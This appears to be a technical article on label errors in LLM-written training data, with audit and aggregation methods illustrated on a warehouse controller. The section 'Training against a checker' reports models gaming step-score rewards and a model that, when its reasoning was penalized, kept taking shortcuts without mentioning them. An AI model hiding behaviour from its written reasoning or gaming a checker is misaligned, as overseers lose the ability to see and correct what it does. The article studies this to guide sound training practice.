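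Suppose a label has K options and a share p of the labels is wrong. After training on many similar examples in the usual way, a network gives each option a probability close to its share of the labels. If the errors are spread evenly at random over the wrong options, the right option has a share of 1 − p and each wrong option has p/(K − 1). With 12 options and 20% errors, these shares are 80% and 1.8%, and the right option stays ahead until p reaches 11/12. If all the errors fall on the same wrong option, the shares are 80% and 20%, and the right option stays ahead only until p reaches 1/2.

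With few examples, chance matters too. Suppose the controller sees five similar orders and learns the most common label. At an error rate of 20%, a wrong label outnumbers the right one about 5.8% of the time if the errors all name the same option, but only about 0.4% of the time if they are spread at random over 11 options. Voting between repeated answers fails for the same reason, because wrong answers that agree add votes to the same option.

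Errors can also depend on the input. Suppose a language model reads dozens as tens, so it mislabels every order that counts in dozens. If those orders make up 2% of a batch and the other labels are correct, the overall error rate is 2%, which doesn't show that the errors are all in one kind of order. The controller will learn the wrong rule for those orders, and more labels from the same model will reinforce it.

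### How much accuracy wrong labels cost

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, November 2026) gives the most direct measurement of this effect for labels written by a language model. Khan and Misri trained Laya, a model of about 395 million parameters that takes a message and a question with named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Laya returns a probability for each option and writes no text, so its task resembles the warehouse controller's.

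Qwen3.8 27B wrote 2,818 training rows and 1,065 test items. It first wrote messages to fit a given answer, then answered them without seeing that answer, and the researchers kept only the rows where the two answers matched. They then replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones and left the test labels unchanged. For random noise, they picked any other option. For systematic noise, they always replaced a given option with the same wrong one, which was the wrong option that models trained on the original labels rated most plausible. For example, the wrong label for a login question was always the one for password questions.

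| Training labels | Rows changed | Accuracy | Change in points | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 86.9% | | +6.6 |
| 10% random errors | 263 | 86.7% | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| 20% random errors | 548 | 83.5% | −3.4 | −12.3 |
| 40% random errors | 1,103 | 78.1% | −8.7 | −24.3 |
| 20% errors between easily confused options | 548 | 79.4% | −7.4 | −7.2 |

At the same rate, errors between easily confused options lowered the score more than twice as much as random errors did, and nearly as much as random errors at twice the rate. Every version still scored higher than Laya did before this training (69.4%).

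The noise also made Laya underconfident. If the engineer sets the controller to send every low-confidence order to a person, a controller trained on noisy labels will send too many. Laya's training software may cause part of this underconfidence, because it adjusts the stated confidence using a sample of the same faulty labels.

Label errors lower accuracy more when there are fewer rows. Adding 20% random errors lowered accuracy by 5.6 points with 1,413 rows and by 3.4 points with the full set. Without added errors, the same 1,413 rows gave 84.3% and 85.4% accuracy in two runs, so training on half the data with the original labels gave higher accuracy than training on all of it with 20% random errors.

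A much simpler classifier based on counts of words and letter sequences lost 6.9 points with 20% random errors and 10.1 with the systematic ones. Laya's pretraining on a large amount of text may have protected it. A small controller trained from scratch could have losses closer to those of the simple classifier.

To see what real errors look like, Khan and Misri had a model from another company's family answer the test items. It disagreed with 3.5% of the labels. In 16 of the 33 disagreements on multiple-choice questions, it chose the option easily confused with the label, compared with about nine expected if it had picked wrong options at random. Real errors therefore seem somewhat closer to systematic than random. At a 3.5% error rate, Khan and Misri estimate a loss of 0.1 points from random errors and 1.3 from systematic ones.

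These figures are rough. Each noise level was run only once, and the result for 10% random errors is compatible with anything from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4. The researchers chose the confused pairs using the test items, which may exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of noise. They did not test errors that always replace an option with the same implausible one, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the errors being consistent and how much from the options being similar. All the data are synthetic, and the training rows and test items come from the same generator, so accuracy on real messages would probably be lower.

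Khan and Misri could measure the harm because they added errors only to the training labels and kept the original test labels. If the warehouse engineer instead tests the controller on a held-out part of the same batch, a systematic error will appear in both the training and test labels, and a controller that has learned the error will score well.

### Wrong steps before a right answer

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested what small models learn from flawed positives. It used three sets of questions with supporting text, for which a program could write and check the reasoning. Each correct trace (the steps written before the answer) named the type of question and then the facts needed to answer it. For the incorrect traces, the program chose a wrong type and irrelevant facts but kept the right final answer.

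The table shows the share of right final answers after training on answers alone, on correct traces and on incorrect traces.

| Questions | Model trained | Answers alone | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events (CoTemp) | Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web searches (MARCO) | Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
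| | Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Short puzzles (bAbI) | Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on incorrect traces gave better answers than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, though in one of those three the difference was only three questions out of 376. Training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of the seven, so these models seldom needed the steps, and wrong steps could do little harm. Correct traces helped a lot in one case, Qwen on web searches, where they beat incorrect traces by six points.

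Training on incorrect traces mostly made the models' own steps worse. On questions about overlapping events, Qwen named the right type 20% of the time, compared with 47% after training on correct traces, and cited the right fact 57% of the time, compared with 79%. On the puzzles, the rate at which both models cited the right facts fell from 25% to zero. On web searches, however, the models cited the right passage more often after training on incorrect traces.

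One question was which other employer a man had while he worked at a university in Lebanon. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on incorrect traces, cited his job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959 and then gave the right answer, a museum in Armenia. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models copy the form of a trace without using its meaning. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), their research group similarly found that models trained from scratch on mazes stayed accurate even when the researchers swapped the traces.

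Newer evidence suggests that correct steps do help on harder problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models learned school maths from steps that a program could check. Training on correct steps substantially improved accuracy on problems outside the range of the training data. But the model trained on correct steps still reached 0.5% of its right answers through invalid steps on problems with 15 operations, and 31.6% on problems with 23.

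If the controller outputs only counts, wrong steps in its training data may do little harm on familiar orders but could do more harm on orders longer than any in the batch.

### Solutions that end in a wrong answer

Other experiments used solutions with a wrong final answer. These solutions may still contain many sound steps, unlike the incorrect traces in the previous experiment, which were wrong throughout.

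In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small Qwen2.5 models write solutions to competition maths problems and trained larger Qwen2.5 models on those solutions. The table shows the larger models' average scores on five tests.

| Model trained | Model that wrote the solutions | Before training | Wrong answers only | All solutions | Right answers only |
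|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 30.7% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 50.8% |
| 14B | 7B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| 32B | 14B | 38.9% | 55.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% |

Training only on solutions with wrong answers raised scores by 13 to 17 points, but training only on solutions with right answers always did better. The two sets differ in size, and the wrong answers tend to come from harder problems, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to either set.

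Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, compared training on equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on 50 solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model that reasons at length, and tested it on 256 competition problems. The model solved 21.2% of the problems on average after training on solutions with wrong answers, and 19.3% after training on solutions with right answers. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, both versions scored 33.6%.

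The two-point difference probably means little, because other sets of 50 correct solutions of similar length gave scores from 19.4% to 21.2%. The comparison with human-written solutions is more important, because the model scored at most 5.5% after training on solutions in which experienced competitors wrote out their thinking on the same 50 problems in detail. Fifty examples can't teach much mathematics. They seem to get the model to use what it already knows in longer attempts and to check its work, even when the final answers in the examples are wrong.

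*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that model-written solutions with wrong answers can be better training data than human-written ones. It argues that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself, and that this can matter as much as correctness.

Two papers from October 2026 support parts of these results. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* repeated the comparison with other models writing the solutions and with science questions. Training on wrong answers remained competitive with training on right ones, and the two resulting models behaved much more like each other than like the original model. In *Stepwise-Querying*, models trained on unfiltered solutions beat those trained only on solutions with right answers. It also cites earlier work in which shuffling or deleting steps did more harm than wrong answers, but another study it cites found that solutions with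 right answers worked better.

These results are compatible with the losses Khan and Misri measured. Laya's label was a single choice, so a wrong label contained nothing useful. A solution several thousand tokens long can end in a wrong number and still demonstrate how to break down a problem. The maths experiments also started with models that had already learned much of the subject, while a new warehouse controller has only its labels to learn from. The maths results therefore don't justify keeping wrong counts.

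### Flawed solutions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples. It makes several attempts at each question, and a program rewards those with the right final answer. A flawed positive, which reaches the right answer through faulty steps, earns the full reward, so training makes those steps more likely.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3 32B to judge the reasoning behind right answers from three models of different sizes. It judged the reasoning unreliable in 20% to 40% of these attempts, and the share was highest on questions that the model rarely answered correctly. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with the usual reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with unreliable reasoning stayed near 30%.

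The researchers then gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with a higher score. They concluded that flawed positives help early in training, when the model has few sound solutions to learn from, but hold it back later.

Their method, flawed-aware policy optimization (FAPO), uses this reward:

- 1 for a right answer with sound steps
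- 1 − λ for a right answer with a flawed step
- −1 for a wrong answer

By default λ is 1, so a flawed positive earns 0. Whether this encourages or discourages it depends on the other attempts at the same question, because training uses each attempt's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table gives the advantage of a flawed positive in two groups of eight attempts.

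| Group of attempts | Usual reward | FAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed, 5 wrong | +1.29 | +0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.38 | −0.71 |

The average FAPO reward is −0.5 in the first group and +0.5 in the second, so a reward of 0 is above average in the first and below average in the second. The difference from the average changes sign when sound attempts start to outnumber wrong ones, so nobody has to set the timing in advance. For other values of λ, the sign changes when the ratio of sound to wrong attempts passes 2/λ − 1.

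A step checker with 4 billion parameters identified the flawed positives. On a test set, 87.5% of its flags were right, and it found 91.4% of the flawed solutions. The table compares the usual reward with FAPO for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Test | Accuracy, usual reward | Accuracy, FAPO | Right answers that were flawed, usual reward | Right answers that were flawed, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
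| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| GPQA | 51.0% | 53.1% | 45.7% | 42.0% |

On GPQA, which is multiple choice, more than 40% of the right answers were still flawed. Qwen3 32B judged the answers for the last two columns and had also labelled the checker's training data, so the judge and the checker may miss the same errors. The researchers also checked 20 right answers per model on each test by hand. They found flaws in 15 of 60 with the usual reward and 9 of 60 with FAPO. This difference is in the same direction, but the sample is small.

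The default may not be the best setting. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 with the usual reward and 36.8 with the default. It scored 39.6 when training discouraged flawed positives earlier, once there was one sound attempt for every two wrong ones. By the formula, this setting means λ = 4/3 and a reward of −1/3 for a flawed positive. The paper lists −1/3 as λ itself, apparently by mistake.

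### Selecting attempts instead of changing the reward

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, kept the reward for the final answer and used step scores only to choose which attempts to train on. Their method, PROF, works as follows:

1. The model makes more attempts than training needs, for example 16 when it needs 8.
2. A process reward model scores the steps of each attempt, and a program averages the scores.
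3. Among attempts with right answers, the program keeps those with the highest averages.
4. Among attempts with wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest averages.
5. It keeps the numbers of right and wrong answers as equal as possible.

This removes attempts where the two signals disagree, such as a right answer with poorly rated steps. The researchers compared it with blending, which adds the average step score to the reward. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests.

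| Model trained | Answer reward only | Blended reward | PROF, wrong answers kept at random | PROF, wrong answers with lowest scores kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending in the step scores did worse than ignoring them. The models learned to write long, repetitive solutions, which raised the average step score without improving the answers. PROF avoided this, but when it also used the scores on wrong answers, Llama did slightly worse than with the ordinary method. The process reward model came from the Qwen family, so it may have judged Llama's solutions less accurately.

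The filter is only somewhat better than discarding solutions at random. In 2,000 samples from the untrained 7B model, Claude judged 26.3% of the solutions with right answers to be flawed. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% for discarding half at random. About 18% of the solutions kept were still flawed.

Claude found flawed reasoning in 8% of the correct answers from the model trained with the ordinary method and 6% of those from the model trained with PROF. The 8% is hard to reconcile with the constant 30% that Ding and colleagues report for the same base model. The two studies used different questions and judges, so it is unclear how much ordinary training reduces flawed reasoning by itself. Neither study compared FAPO with PROF.

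### Training against a checker

Any checker that affects the reward rewards the model for satisfying the checker, whether or not the reasoning improves. The repetitive solutions produced by blending are one example. Ding and colleagues saw another when they rewarded the share of steps before the first error. The model wrote only the steps it was confident in. Accuracy rose at first and then stalled, and the solutions became harder to follow.

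FAPO's reward is less exposed to this because padding or shortening a solution can't make it score higher than any other sound solution. FAPO still rewards errors that the checker misses. PROF keeps the step score out of the reward, but it trains on the right answers whose steps scored best, so the model could still drift towards whatever the checker overrates. The rubric-based reward described earlier has the same weakness.

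Penalizing a model's reasoning can also hide a problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

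Something similar could happen in the warehouse. If the engineer penalizes every reasoning field that contains "items = packs + items per pack", the language model may stop writing the rule but keep using it. The counts would be just as wrong, and the reasoning field would no longer show why.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that data can pass a safety screen and still harm the model trained on it. The engineer should therefore reserve at least one check for testing the trained model, and not use it to filter data or compute the reward.

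## Estimating the error rate and deciding which labels to keep

An engineer with 10,000 warehouse labels can't check them all by hand, but can get a good estimate of how many are wrong by carefully checking a few hundred. The engineer can then use separate estimates for different kinds of order to decide which labels to keep, fix or discard.

### Auditing a random sample

A program should choose the audit sample at random from the whole batch, because the first 400 records may all come from the same week. Suppose people check 400 records and find 12 errors. The estimated error rate is 3%, but another sample of 400 would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many samples, it includes the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval works well when errors are rare. If a share p̂ of n records is wrong and z = 1.96, its two ends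 are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 errors in 400, this gives a range of about 1.7% to 5.2%. The width of the range depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the batch size, unless the sample is a large part of the batch. Halving the width takes about four times as many checks.

A batch can contain errors even if a sample from it has none. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). After n checks without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 checks without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

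These formulas assume that the engineer fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps checking labels until the interval looks good enough will sometimes stop after a run that has unusually few errors by chance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives intervals that remain valid no matter when the audit stops.

### What counts as an error, and who checks

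The error rate depends on whether the engineer counts records or values. A warehouse record has 16 values, so 400 records have 6,400. If the 12 wrong records contain 20 wrong values, 3% of records are wrong but only 0.3% of values. The engineer should use the unit that the controller learns from, such as the whole list of counts or the whole plan. Using 6,400 as the sample size in the formula would make the interval too narrow, because wrong values cluster in the same records.

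The check should also be blind. Each checker reads the order and writes down the counts before seeing the model's label, and a program compares the two. Someone who sees [3,4,0,2,3] first may accept it just because it adds up to 12.

Ideally, two people check each record independently, though this takes time. In *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two undergraduates judged each of 864 maths proofs and a third settled disagreements, which took about 90 hours.

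When checkers disagree, the order may be unclear. Nakamura and colleagues found that 13 language models disagreed most on the texts that also divided human coders. They argue that a difference between a model and a person shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. They recommend having people review texts on which models disagree, then clarifying the instructions. In the warehouse audit, checkers could mark each label as right, wrong or unclear. If they marked 12 of 400 labels wrong and 8 unclear, the engineer would report an error rate of 3% to 5%, before allowing for sampling error.

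Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) conclude in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that high agreement between checkers is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good dataset.

### Sampling each group separately

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 orders are long. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 of them, too few to say much about long orders. The engineer could instead check 200 short orders and 200 long ones. If 2 of the short orders (1%) and 20 of the long ones (10%) are wrong, the overall estimate weights each rate by the group's share of the batch:

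0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

Dividing 22 errors by 400 checks would give 5.5%, which is the wrong estimate for the batch because long orders make up half of the sample but only 5% of the batch. The estimate also needs correcting if the engineer checks uncertain labels more often than others. The engineer then weights each checked label by the inverse of its chance of selection.

### What a second model can measure

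Suppose a second model labels 1,000 orders and disagrees with the first on 60. A person checks those 60 and finds that the first model was wrong on 35, so at least 3.5% of its labels are wrong. The other 940 may contain errors that the two models share, which only a human check of those labels can reveal. If people check 200 of the 940 and find 4 errors (2%), the 940 probably contain about 19, which raises the estimated error rate from 3.5% to 5.4%.

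The second model can also act as a judge that flags labels it considers wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the judge's raw results are generally biased, because it misses some errors and raises false alarms. If e is the true error rate, c the share of wrong labels that the judge flags and f the share of right labels that it flags, the share of all labels flagged is F = ce + f(1 − e). Therefore

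e = (F − f) / (c − f)

If the judge flags 10% of the batch, and it flags 80% of wrong labels (c) and 5% of correct ones (f), the true error rate is about 6.7%. If c is really 60%, the true error rate is about 9.1%. Measuring c requires known errors, and an audit that finds only 12 gives a very rough estimate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using the same values of c and f for different models without a good reason. An engineer who switches to a new labelling model should measure both values again, because the new model may make errors that the judge rarely catches.

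### Inferring error rates from several labellers

Comparing the labels of three or more labellers can give an estimate of each one's error rate without gold labels, if their errors are independent. Dawid and Skene developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) to handle patient records, where the true answer was often unavailable.

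A simple case shows why this is possible. Three models, A, B and C, say whether each order is fragile, and each is equally accurate on fragile and ordinary orders. If models i and j have accuracies aᵢ and aⱼ, and they agree on a share gᵢⱼ of the orders, then

2gᵢⱼ − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Three pairs of models give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Suppose A agrees with each of B and C on 68% of orders, and B and C agree with each other on 58%. Then A's accuracy, a_A, satisfies (2a_A − 1)² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.16 = 0.81. If the models are better than chance, A is right 95% of the time, and B and C are each right 70%.

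The full method handles any number of options and lets each labeller confuse some options more than others. It works as follows:

1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. For each labeller, estimate how often it gives each answer for each true label.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of every possible true label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

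Suppose B and C say that an order is fragile and A says that it isn't. If half of all orders are fragile, the evidence for "fragile" is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 and the evidence against is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855. The probability that the order is fragile is 22%, so the method picks A's label over the majority's.

Dawid and Skene's method can be much more accurate than majority voting when labellers have different strengths. In a simulation with three labels per item and error rates that depended on the true category, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports 88.1% accuracy for the method and 79.4% for majority voting.

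The method assumes that, once the true label is known, one labeller's answer gives no information about another's. Suppose B is a copy of A, both are right 80% of the time, and C is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of theirs. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 74% of orders. The equations count the agreement between the copies as evidence of accuracy, so they give A and B an accuracy of 100% and C, the best labeller, only 74%.

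Language models often make the same errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) accounts for this by adding a term for each pair of models that measures how strongly their votes are related. The paper tests this on yes-or-no judgements by six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how often the combined answer was right.

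| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Pairwise terms that depend on the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a summary | 60% | 61% | 68% |

The better method used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task to estimate its extra terms. It still got about a third of the summaries wrong, so it doesn't replace an audit.

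Two labellers have only one agreement rate between them, which isn't enough to determine either labeller's accuracy. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two models as labellers and took the starting values for Dawid and Skene's method from 400 human labels.

### Combining a few human checks with many model checks

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average from a small human-labelled sample and a large set of model predictions. The human sample measures how far off the model is, and the method corrects for this. To estimate an error rate, let Yᵢ be 1 if people find an error in record i, and fᵢ be 1 if a model flags the record. With n audited records and N others, the estimate is

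(λ/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − λfᵢ)

The first sum covers the N records that people did not check, and the second covers the n records they checked. The weight λ sets how much the model's flags count. In the original method, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased.

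Suppose people audit 400 of the 10,000 warehouse records and find 12 errors. The model flags 20 of those 400 records, including 10 of the 12 errors, and flags 5.5% of the other 9,600. With λ = 1, the estimated error rate is 5.5% + (12 − 20)/400 = 3.5%. The table compares the methods, with margins of error from the usual large-sample approximation.

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin, in points |
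|---|---|---|
| Human checks only | 3.00% | ±1.67 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 3.50% | ±1.75 |
| Combined, λ = 0.5 | 3.25% | ±1.32 |

With λ = 1, the model does not narrow the margin, because it is wrong about 12 of the audited records, the same as the number of errors. With λ = 0.5, which is close to the best value here, the margin is as small as about 650 human checks would give. When errors are rare, a model saves much human work only if it raises very few false alarms.

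Using the model's flags without correction would give an estimated error rate of 5.5%. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found that confidence intervals that treated predictions as true answers missed the true value in every application it tested. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) showed that sampling by group can make the corrected intervals considerably narrower.

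### Methods that guarantee a maximum error rate

Two methods from 2025 offer a guarantee about the labels that go into training, not just an estimate. Both need an uncertainty score for each label, such as the model's stated confidence.

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a method for limiting the error rate of a whole dataset. People first label a random sample. For each possible cut-off on the uncertainty score, a program uses the sample to calculate an upper bound on the errors that would remain if people labelled every item above that cut-off. The program then picks the highest cut-off that keeps this bound within the target, and people label the items above it.

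The table shows results for GPT-4o. The target is an error rate of at most 5%, which the method should meet in at least 95% of trials. The third column gives the error rate that 95% of trials did not exceed.

| Task | Errors, GPT-4o alone | Errors, combined labels | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 4.1% | 14% |
| Stance of headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 4.6% | 28% |
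| Misinformation | 18.6% | 3.8% | 18% |

People still had to label most of the items because GPT-4o made many errors. A simpler rule, which accepted every label with a stated uncertainty below 10%, saved 63% of the human labels for headlines but left an error rate of 10.1%. The same rule left an error rate of only 3.0% for political bias, so a confidence threshold that works on one task can fail on another. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article raised the share of human labels saved on political bias to 42%.

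Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, limit the expected share of errors among the accepted labels only. Their method, Conformal Labeling, looks at the wrong labels in a human-checked sample and asks how many would pass a given threshold. The estimated error rate among accepted labels is roughly

(wrong labels in the batch × share of known wrong labels that pass) / labels accepted

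Suppose about 400 of 10,000 labels are wrong. If a quarter of the known wrong labels pass a threshold and 8,000 labels pass overall, about 100 of those 8,000 are wrong, or 1.25%. The method accepts as many labels as it can while keeping a slightly more cautious estimate of this error rate below the target.

On medical exam questions, 28.9% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers were wrong. With a target error rate of 10%, the method accepted 55% of the answers, and 9.9% of those were wrong on average. On maths problems, a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B got 5.2% of its answers wrong, and the method accepted 95% of its answers at a target of 5%.

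This guarantee holds only on average, so a single batch can exceed the target. Results varied much more with 100 human-checked labels than with 500. If the warehouse audit finds 12 errors, the threshold will depend on just those 12.

Both guarantees depend on correct human labels. They also cover the labels as a whole, so a rare kind of order could have a much higher error rate. Huang and colleagues describe an extension that sets a limit for each group.

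### Filters that people use in practice

Many projects use a simpler rule and keep a label only if repeated answers agree. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) had GPT-4 and GPT-4o look for distorted thinking in 2,530 messages to therapists. They ran each prompt five times and kept labels that appeared in at least four runs. After they removed ambiguous cases, 1,888 to 2,369 messages remained, depending on the model and temperature.

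Models trained on GPT-4's labels scored higher than models trained on the original human labels. But each was tested on labels from the same source as its training data, so the higher scores may only mean that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict. Three experts compared the two kinds of label on 101 messages where they differed. The experts had no clear preference and agreed little with each other (a kappa of 0.20).

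The filter can accept conflicting labels for the same message, so passing it proves little about whether a label is correct. In one test, a mother wrote that her five-year-old daughter was hearing voices. GPT-4 labelled the message as "personalization" (taking undue responsibility for events) in all five runs, while GPT-4o found no distortion in any of its five runs.

Yang and colleagues combined agreement with human checks of each group of data. They wanted maths proofs labelled as valid or invalid, to train a model that judges proofs. Their procedure had three stages:

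1. Three models judged each proof five times in total, and the researchers kept it only if all five judgements agreed.
2. They divided the proofs into groups by the source of the problem, the prompting method and the model that wrote the proof.
3. People checked a sample from each group in three rounds. The labels had to match the human judgements at least 75%, 80% and then 90% of the time, or the researchers discarded the whole group.

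They accepted 18 of 30 groups, and agreement with people in those groups averaged 94.3%. This took under 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 or more to check everything. The 94.3% doesn't apply to all 20,904 examples in the final training set. Models labelled 15,076 of them, 4,339 came from human sources such as official solutions and students' work, and 1,489 were deliberately bad proofs.

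Some accepted groups could be much worse than the average, because the smallest audits checked only 30 proofs. That is enough to catch a very bad group, but a group could pass the last round with 27 matches. The researchers calculate that this result shows, with 90% confidence, only that agreement in the group is above 79.1%. A group with 15% wrong labels would get at least 27 matches about a third of the time.

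A single model can also filter its own output. In *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents* (Monfared, Flek and Karimi, 2026), Qwen2.5 14B wrote restaurant reviews to fit given labels, then checked whether each review matched. The check raised the share of matching examples from 44% to 78%, as judged by a separate model, when the label listed the things reviewed. When the label also included the opinion of each thing, the share rose only from 18% to 34%, so most examples that passed the check still did not match their labels.

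### What filtering removes

Suppose several models label 10,000 orders. They agree on 9,000, of which 2% are wrong, and split on 1,000, of which 20% are wrong. The batch therefore has 180 + 200 = 380 errors, or 3.8%. The engineer has three options:

| Decision on the split orders | Orders left | Errors left | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 10,000 | 380 | 3.8% |
| Drop them | 9,000 | 180 | 2.0% |
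| Have people relabel them, with 1% errors | 10,000 | 190 | 1.9% |

Dropping the split orders removes 200 wrong labels but also 800 right ones, many of them for hard orders. As with dropping records that fail to parse, this biases the batch towards easy orders, and a test on the filtered batch won't reveal the bias. Yang and colleagues avoided this in their test set by including proofs the models had disagreed on.

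Relabelling requires 1,000 human checks but gives about the same error rate without losing the hard orders. Neither choice affects the 180 errors that all the models share. These are more likely to be systematic, and so more harmful in training.

### A decision procedure for the warehouse batch

The engineer first sets a limit, for example that at most 2% of the records in any group may be wrong. The checks then run from cheapest to most expensive:

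1. **Programs check every record.** They parse it, validate the schema, add up the counts, compare the counts with the steps and execute the plan. They repair differences in notation and send other failures back for relabelling, without filling in default values.
2. **Models label every order again.** The same model gives a second answer and a different model gives a third. A program marks each order as agreed or split.
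3. **A program sorts the orders into groups.** The groups reflect likely causes of error, such as long orders, orders in packs, missing details and disagreement between models.
4. **People check a random sample from every group.** They work blind, with sample sizes fixed in advance, and include groups in which all the answers agree.
5. **The engineer compares each group's interval with the limit.** If the whole interval is below 2%, the group passes. If the whole interval is above 2%, the decision depends on what caused the errors. If the limit falls inside the interval, the group needs a larger sample.

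The table shows invented results for 10,000 orders after 700 human checks.

| Group | Orders | Errors found | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short orders, answers agree | 7,000 | 1 of 400 | 0.0% to 1.4% | Accept |
| Orders in packs, answers agree | 1,500 | 30 of 150 | 14% to 27% | Repair: every error comes from adding packs instead of multiplying |
| Long orders, answers split | 1,000 | 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% | Relabel by hand: the errors have no common cause, and the controller needs these orders |
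| Orders with missing details | 500 | 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% | Reject: the right counts can't be worked out from the order |

The orders in packs would have passed any agreement filter. A program can recalculate their counts if it can read the number of packs and the pack size from the order. Otherwise, the engineer can correct the prompt and run the model again. The warehouse could ask customers for the details missing from the rejected orders. Alternatively, the engineer could add an "unknown" option to the schema and use these orders to teach the controller when to ask for help.

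After a repair or relabelling, people need to check a new random sample from the group. Fixing only the errors from the first sample would make that sample look perfect while the rest of the group stayed the same. Sensor selections still need the separate prediction test described earlier.

The engineer should keep the audited orders out of training and use their human labels to test the controller, because other labels from the batch may contain the model's systematic errors. As in the audit, the overall score should weight each group by its share of real orders.
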